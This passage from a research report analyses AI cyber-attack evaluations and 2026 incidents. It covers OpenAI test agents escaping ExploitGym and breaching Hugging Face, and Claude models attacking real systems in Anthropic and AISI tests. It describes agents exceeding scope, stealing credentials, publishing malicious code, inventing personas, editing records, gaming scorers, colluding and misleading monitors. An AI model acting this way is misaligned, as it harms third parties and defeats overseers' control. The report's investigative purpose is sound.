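Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a harder test because other AI tools had already scanned its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. This is only one project, and people had examined it so thoroughly that few flaws may have been left for any model to find.

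Ho concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could matter a great deal in practice because people have to check what the models report, and less checking would save attackers the same labour as defenders.

### What the field evidence shows

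Reports of real attacks avoid the problem of artificial networks, but they have gaps of their own. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agent software designed for authorised security testing. Attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let attackers work on a larger scale.

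The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability that typical attackers didn't already have. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, similarly expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than their goals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency takes a similar view of tactics, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026). Its author, Patrick Miller, points out that speed alone is a serious problem for industrial control systems, whose owners may be unable to install updates within three days.

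Three weeks before the NCSC's November announcement, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. At that point experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements are compatible, because if existing attackers switch to AI tools, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even if the total does not. The NCSC doesn't give a count that would show how much of the increase is new activity.

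Field reports also leave out attacks that nobody detected, and victims can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. A novel attack would be more likely to go undetected than a familiar one, so "no novel attacks" applies only to the incidents the NCSC could examine.

On 1 December, the day of the Zero Energy results, the agency published a post with a more urgent title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This is consistent with its view in November, less than a week earlier, when it was describing what attackers were doing with the tools they had. AISI's results concern the best closed models with their safeguards disabled, which few attackers can use. If open models still trail closed ones by the 4 to 7 months AISI estimated in July, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. That is a rough guide at best,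 because AISI based its estimate on older models and Kimi K3 was much further behind in exploit development.

### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

The main reason to think tests overstate the danger is that they lack defenders. If an agent needs 15 hours to cross a network, a security team has 15 hours to notice it, and agents have often been noisy. GPT-6 Astra was also no better than its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's short tests. Real attackers must also get past misuse filters and break into the network first, and real networks are less tidy than the test ranges. Until December, sceptics could also say that AISI had shown success only on networks with planted weaknesses.

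That last argument doesn't apply to Zero Energy, which also weakens the general one. The agents got through real security controls without a prepared route, although some protections were off and a configuration mistake let them bypass the outer defences. A security team might still have stopped them, but many organisations don't have one on duty at all hours, and the AI defender in *Synthetic APTs* failed every time on the company network.

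Tests can also understate what an agent could do, because evaluators cap the budget, usually try one scaffold and don't let a human expert steer. AISI says better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results on Zero Energy. This matters most where a model failed or was still improving when it reached the budget limit. It matters little where GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded in every run, though the same agent might manage a harder network with more help.

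Tests on one network also leave out an attacker's choice of target. Someone who wants to break into a particular bank has to get past that bank's defences, so a range without defenders may badly overstate their chance of success. Someone who will take any victim can try thousands of organisations and move on from those that resist. At a 2% success rate, 1,000 attempts would produce 20 break-ins on average. Reliable success on weak networks therefore matters more to that attacker than failure on strong ones. The November reports of familiar weaknesses being exploited faster and more cheaply fit this pattern.

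The published tests therefore probably overstate the danger to a well-monitored organisation facing a single agent, but they are more likely to understate the total harm from many cheap attempts on poorly protected ones. Researchers could measure the overstatement by repeating Zero Energy with and without a security team that responds. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with real-time incident response, but the December range did not have it.

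## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had switched off its misuse filters for the test, as evaluators usually do, and relied on isolation to contain the agents. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation.

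### Three investigations

Three separate investigations reconstructed what happened from different records. Hugging Face used the traces left on its own systems and published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI used its server logs and the agents' transcripts, and released a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published their report the same day. For that report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged.

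OpenAI limited the outside investigation mostly to 7–13 July, and Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies for some technical details of the break-in. The independent evidence is therefore strongest on what the agents did and wrote during that week. Almost all the public information about the earlier warnings and the later compromise of OpenAI's own computers comes from OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Event | Main source |
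|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | OpenAI |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet during training | OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, which continues | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline | OpenAI |
| 7 July | Testing resumes | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues |
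| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | All three |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents compromise OpenAI's research computers, and an alert starts an investigation | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement | OpenAI |

### Warnings from May to early July

Many of OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, so OpenAI ran an internal server that supplied the extra software packages they sometimes needed. The agents shared this server, and it did not keep their activity separate. They used it to communicate with each other and later to get out of the test environment.

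On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file wrote a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they did not have to break into anything to do this.

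By 26 May, agents had used a vulnerability in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and found agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

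The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic made the server unavailable. Staff investigated and found an unauthorised user and other signs of compromise. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt one running early the next day, without the shared login or the vulnerable routes.

OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see why it mattered. Yet its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The company had enough information to recognise a pattern, but the people deciding whether to resume testing apparently did not have all of it. OpenAI now acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

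The repair closed the route that the agents had used but did not change their tendency to look for one. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received begin at about 21:00 UTC that day. According to OpenAI, the agents next connected to the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours later.

### Into Hugging Face's production systems

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new ExploitGym experiments and meant to keep each one isolated. On 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. At about 23:00 UTC, it posted its first message, asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

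On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base with better internet access. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The agents also used a stranger's account at another company to store files and stolen credentials.

The next day an agent found working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early on 11 July, an agent used a vulnerability to read data from Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of the service to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

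By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production workers, the units that process datasets. The agents took full control of at least one underlying server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. The data they copied included a 731 MB private file from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. They proposed a code change in one private repository, but it never became part of the product.

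The attack had slowed before Hugging Face shut it down. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues list as the attack's most important coordinators had exited by then or soon after. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but do not know which. Other agents were still copying source code on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out. Since the sudden stop seems to have had nothing to do with either company's defences, the damage the agents did is a poor guide to how far they could have gone.

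### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. In its 16 July disclosure, it reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data.

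Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It recognised, however, that the attacker was an autonomous agent system. Before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

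In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July. The attackers spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside its infrastructure. Counting only the actions Hugging Face could recover, they averaged one every 22 seconds for four and a half days.

The security company Elastic reports that Hugging Face used its own AI agents for this reconstruction because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked the attack data. The attacking agents had no such filters. Safeguards that treat all attack data alike can hinder defenders without stopping an attacker who has an unfiltered model.

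Hugging Face had cut off the intruders six days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

### The compromise of OpenAI's own computers

A separate attack on OpenAI's own research systems triggered the alert that eventually led the company to the answer. On 19 July, agents in one run used a known vulnerability to take full control of a server. In another run, agents found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different final training. Deleting a message board or an account would not have been enough to stop them, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

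The agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's cloud servers. They also read 956 entries in a store of passwords, keys and other secrets, some of them for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They set up network entry points that may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read the secrets at about 14:43 and took full control of the server at 15:59. OpenAI might have prevented much of the damage by stopping the runs as soon as the alert came in. At 17:34, an agent solved a challenge from the test by attacking the intended program.

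OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored at the other company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The matching evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies had mistaken two attacks for one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

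OpenAI found no impact on its customers' data or its products. Outsiders have not confirmed OpenAI's account of 19 July, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate. However, the account is detailed, and much of it is unflattering to OpenAI.

### How the agents worked together

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The internal model was similar in size to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

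Sol accounted for 122 (about 10%) of the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI selected for mentioning the board. That is twice its share of the attackers, so Sol agents may have been less inclined to join the attack once they knew of the board. Both shares are rough, and the public record does not show how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. Even so, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, and others copied small amounts of private data.

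The agents divided up the work. One with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task and little budget left. It then became a leading coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents named owners for shared tools, asked each other to hold off on risky changes and allowed vetoes. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

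Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could crash their runs but might produce useful information for the others. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already lost its chance of a valid score and that the result could "save hundreds". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached.

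They have better evidence for the scale of the collaboration than for its quality. They had a nearly complete copy of the messages, which they could count. But the transcripts were far too long to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was itself one of the two models under investigation. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reporting on, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated those agents were. The figure of 700 attackers comes from Sol's classification of the transcripts.

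### What the agents wanted

The agents had little to gain from Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. They did not submit the flag on its own because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its judge to reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not included this check in its version of the test, so the flag alone would have passed.

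The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a judge that did not exist. They looked for ways to make an invalid pass seem legitimate, and some altered small parts of their own transcripts. They turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scoring worked.

The two August reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had Sol analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol found that 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

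Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels carefully, and they note that the motives were often hard to separate, since a record of an earlier run might reveal both a solution and the scoring method. The two reports may also reflect different stages of the incident. On 8 July, agents were asking for public material related to their tasks, which fits OpenAI's description. By 11 July, many had concluded that their tasks had no solution, so they had more reason to focus on the scorer. Both reports describe agents trying to get a passing score, and neither presents harm to Hugging Face as a goal.

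### Why they joined an attack they knew was out of scope

The agents' instructions told them to use only the vulnerability specified in their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that they or others were going beyond this. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The sample is too small to show how many agents recognised the problem. But the investigators found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test, so confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain the agents' behaviour.

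Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's servers, but kept using the stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it regarded this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The agent that had proposed the email complied. The agents could therefore recognise a limit and keep to it, but they did not apply this one to the break-in itself.

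None of the agents alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the right ones to report to.

The other agents seem to have been an important influence. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many took on a share of the work without a clear idea of how it would help with their own task. This suggests that tests on single agents could miss behaviour that appears only in groups. The size of the effect cannot be measured from the incident, because there was no comparison group of similar agents working on the same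 tasks without the message board.

### Causes in training and in the test

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

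OpenAI also found precursors in the models' training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In later reviews, OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to break out of the intended limits had become more common over training runs that contributed to the internal model.

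The collaboration probably has a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to channels they improvised. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. On 4 September, Willison (2026) wrote about the discovery of another message board that OpenAI's agents had used, this one on public wikis rather than the package server.

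The internal model was in training while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through the server. The warnings in May and June therefore concerned training as well as network security. As long as the route stayed open, an agent could earn a reward by using it to complete a task, and training would then strengthen the behaviour that OpenAI later had to contain.

The set-up of the test mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the system prompt and software of OpenAI's commercial products instead of the simpler prompts used in research. This suggests that clear instructions about boundaries can help a great deal, at least in a test designed with this incident in mind. Even so,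 a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

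## The Anthropic and UK AISI incidents: test agents on the live internet

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. On 28 July, AISI caught an agent attacking a real software project from one of its cyber ranges. OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier to get online, whereas the agents in the Anthropic and AISI tests already had internet access. Their behaviour is therefore evidence of what agents do with internet access, but not much evidence of how well containment works.

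### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers three incidents across six runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth incident, a single run from January that the first search had missed. In each of the seven runs, an agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours on a capture-the-flag task in an environment built by Irregular. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope.

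| Model | Runs | What the agent reached | Known harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early checkpoint) | 1 | A third party's machine | Took administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information | The token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and several hundred rows of user data, changed records and deleted a user account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
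| Internal research model | 1 | A real company's application | Downloaded files and left a remote-control script | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and then a security company's live database | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials | The session timed out |

In three of the four incidents, the agent looked beyond its intended target after failing with it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on the fictional company before it found the real one. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model then scanned about 9,000 others. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. Anthropic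 is less concerned about this incident than the others, partly for that reason, and has studied it in less depth.

Mythos 5 still had a working target, but decided early to attack it through PyPI. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that deliberately run new packages in isolation. This limited the damage, but the agent had no control over who installed the package.

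Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither organisation had detected the activity. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and six runs are 0.004% of that total. This percentage is not a useful measure of how often agents misbehave, because many of the other agents may have had no open connection or no reason to look for one.

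### AISI's incident

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged its proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

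AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The out-of-scope activity started on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it three days later, when data left a test system through Tor, an anonymity network, and stopped every run within an hour of that alert. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the open internet in this way or to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed that models with alignment training did not need such instructions.

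Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents in the company's own four incidents. Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test. The same model can therefore behave worse in a different environment, even if its developer's own tests found no such behavior.

### Rates per model, and why the runs are not independent

AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The intervals below use the Wilson formula.

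| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Rate | 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% | 0 |

By Fisher's exact test, two equally inclined models would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time, but the test assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

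An agent that finds a working account and a plan left by another agent is in a different position from one that starts with nothing. Suppose that five of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of scope did so only because of such traces. Only four of the 43 runs would then have gone out of scope on their own, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The figure of five is invented, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on the runs being independent. The intervals in the table also assume independence, so they are too narrow. The order of the runs matters too, since agents that started later had more traces to find.

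Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs may have the same problem. While attacking the real company, the agent came across user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. It is safer to count these runs as one incident than as four separate pieces of evidence about the model.

### What the models said about their targets

In July, Anthropic said that its models had mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation, which was arguably reasonable because the prompt had told them they were offline and test ranges often include realistic details. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

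About six weeks later, Anthropic changed its explanation and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies its plan, and to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

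Even taken at face value, the models' reasoning supports the July explanation in only two of the four incidents. Mythos 5 and the research model described the internet they had reached as simulated. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. The early Opus 4.6 also never called its surroundings simulated, and it treated the machines it attacked as part of the challenge.

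### The resampling experiments

Anthropic used resampling to find out what drove the models' behaviour. Researchers take the transcript up to a chosen action, change one piece of evidence, and have the model continue from there many times. They compare these continuations with those from the original transcript. If a model attacks because it thinks the target is fake, stronger evidence that the target is real should make it attack less.

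Mythos 5 needed very strong evidence that its target was real before it would abandon its plan. When the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, realistic evidence raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an outright statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

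A reminder to stay in scope became less effective as Mythos 5 kept working. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the momentum from this activity also shaped how the model interpreted new evidence.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap may be legitimate, because the copies had not seen the prompt that said there was no internet access. But the prompt did not change during the incident, so it can't explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less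 often over time. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the share of continuations in which the model interacted with the company's system (69% before, 67% after), which makes sense because the model already considered the company real. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, mostly harmless reading of public pages and data. An explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's behavior may therefore be fairly simple to fix, whereas Mythos 5 needed much more to change course.

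The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half the runs would continue for more than 120 actions. If the decisions were correlated, some runs might never stop. However, when the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had looked for that option but could not use it.

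In these experiments, the model starts from a history in which it has already begun to misbehave, so it may simply continue the pattern. This weakness matters less when Anthropic compares two versions of the same history, as in the tests with added evidence, than when it reports a single rate such as the 5.5%.

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the models' internal activity, using tools that translate it into words. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 carried an internal signal that the environment was real. The tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

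Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the commands and their results. An explanation that sounds sincere can make harmful actions harder to spot, whether or not the model believes it.

### AISI's October study

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to AISI's most serious run. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside it on 23 October. The two organisations shared their findings as they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review.

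Järviniemi and colleagues took the scaffold's summary of the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They reworded its description of the maintainer as a "persona", which presented a wrong guess as fact, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the tool outputs so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person.

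After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that it would. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 87%. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so a sample could count without malicious code reaching the maintainer.

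Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also often attacked in situations where they said real people would be harmed. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models in this comparison that never continued. The wording of the question affects the result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

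A model may answer correctly when asked because the question raises an issue that it ignores while working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of that training to test the idea. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a model's good answers about ethics how it will act as an agent.

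The study also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, but many human developers have such files too. In about a third, it made the circular argument that the exercise had to be solvable, so the attack must be the intended solution.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and good arguments for that conclusion were easy to find. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 became more confident in the simulation as its attack went on. An AI judge that saw only the tool calls and their results found that the new evidence pointed away from any link with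 the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

### Replications in simulated environments

Because a few incidents can't show how common a behaviour is, Anthropic and AISI built simulated cyber challenges in which an AI model, the auditor, simulates the rest of the world. AISI generated 100 scenarios with a version of Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and told each agent that earlier attempts had failed. In Anthropic's scenarios, the agent could solve the challenge only by going outside the permitted scope.

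| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

The Anthropic figures count any severe action, such as faking an identity or deceiving someone, while the AISI figures cover only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic's auditor also tried to draw out bad behaviour. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests.

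Two of the low AISI figures are less reliable than the others. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so it may have stopped before it reached the last stage. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might go ahead. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other five models mainly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful.

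Anthropic found a similar pattern outside hacking. It gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without testing the limits of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's account, in which rewards for cheating during training came before the real attack.

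### Better behaviour, or better detection of tests?

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the two organisations over whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic thinks better training is responsible, while Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

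A simulation can overstate the danger a model poses, because a model that realises the targets are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. The test can also understate the danger if the model realises that someone is testing its alignment, since it may then behave better than usual.

Both problems appear in the data. In Anthropic's replications, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack, so Opus 5.5's perfect record may depend partly on recognising the test.

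Anthropic's best evidence for a real improvement comes from its training experiments. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries and one without. Some of these tasks were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Employees found the version without the tasks more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it started from a checkpoint partway through training and added a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

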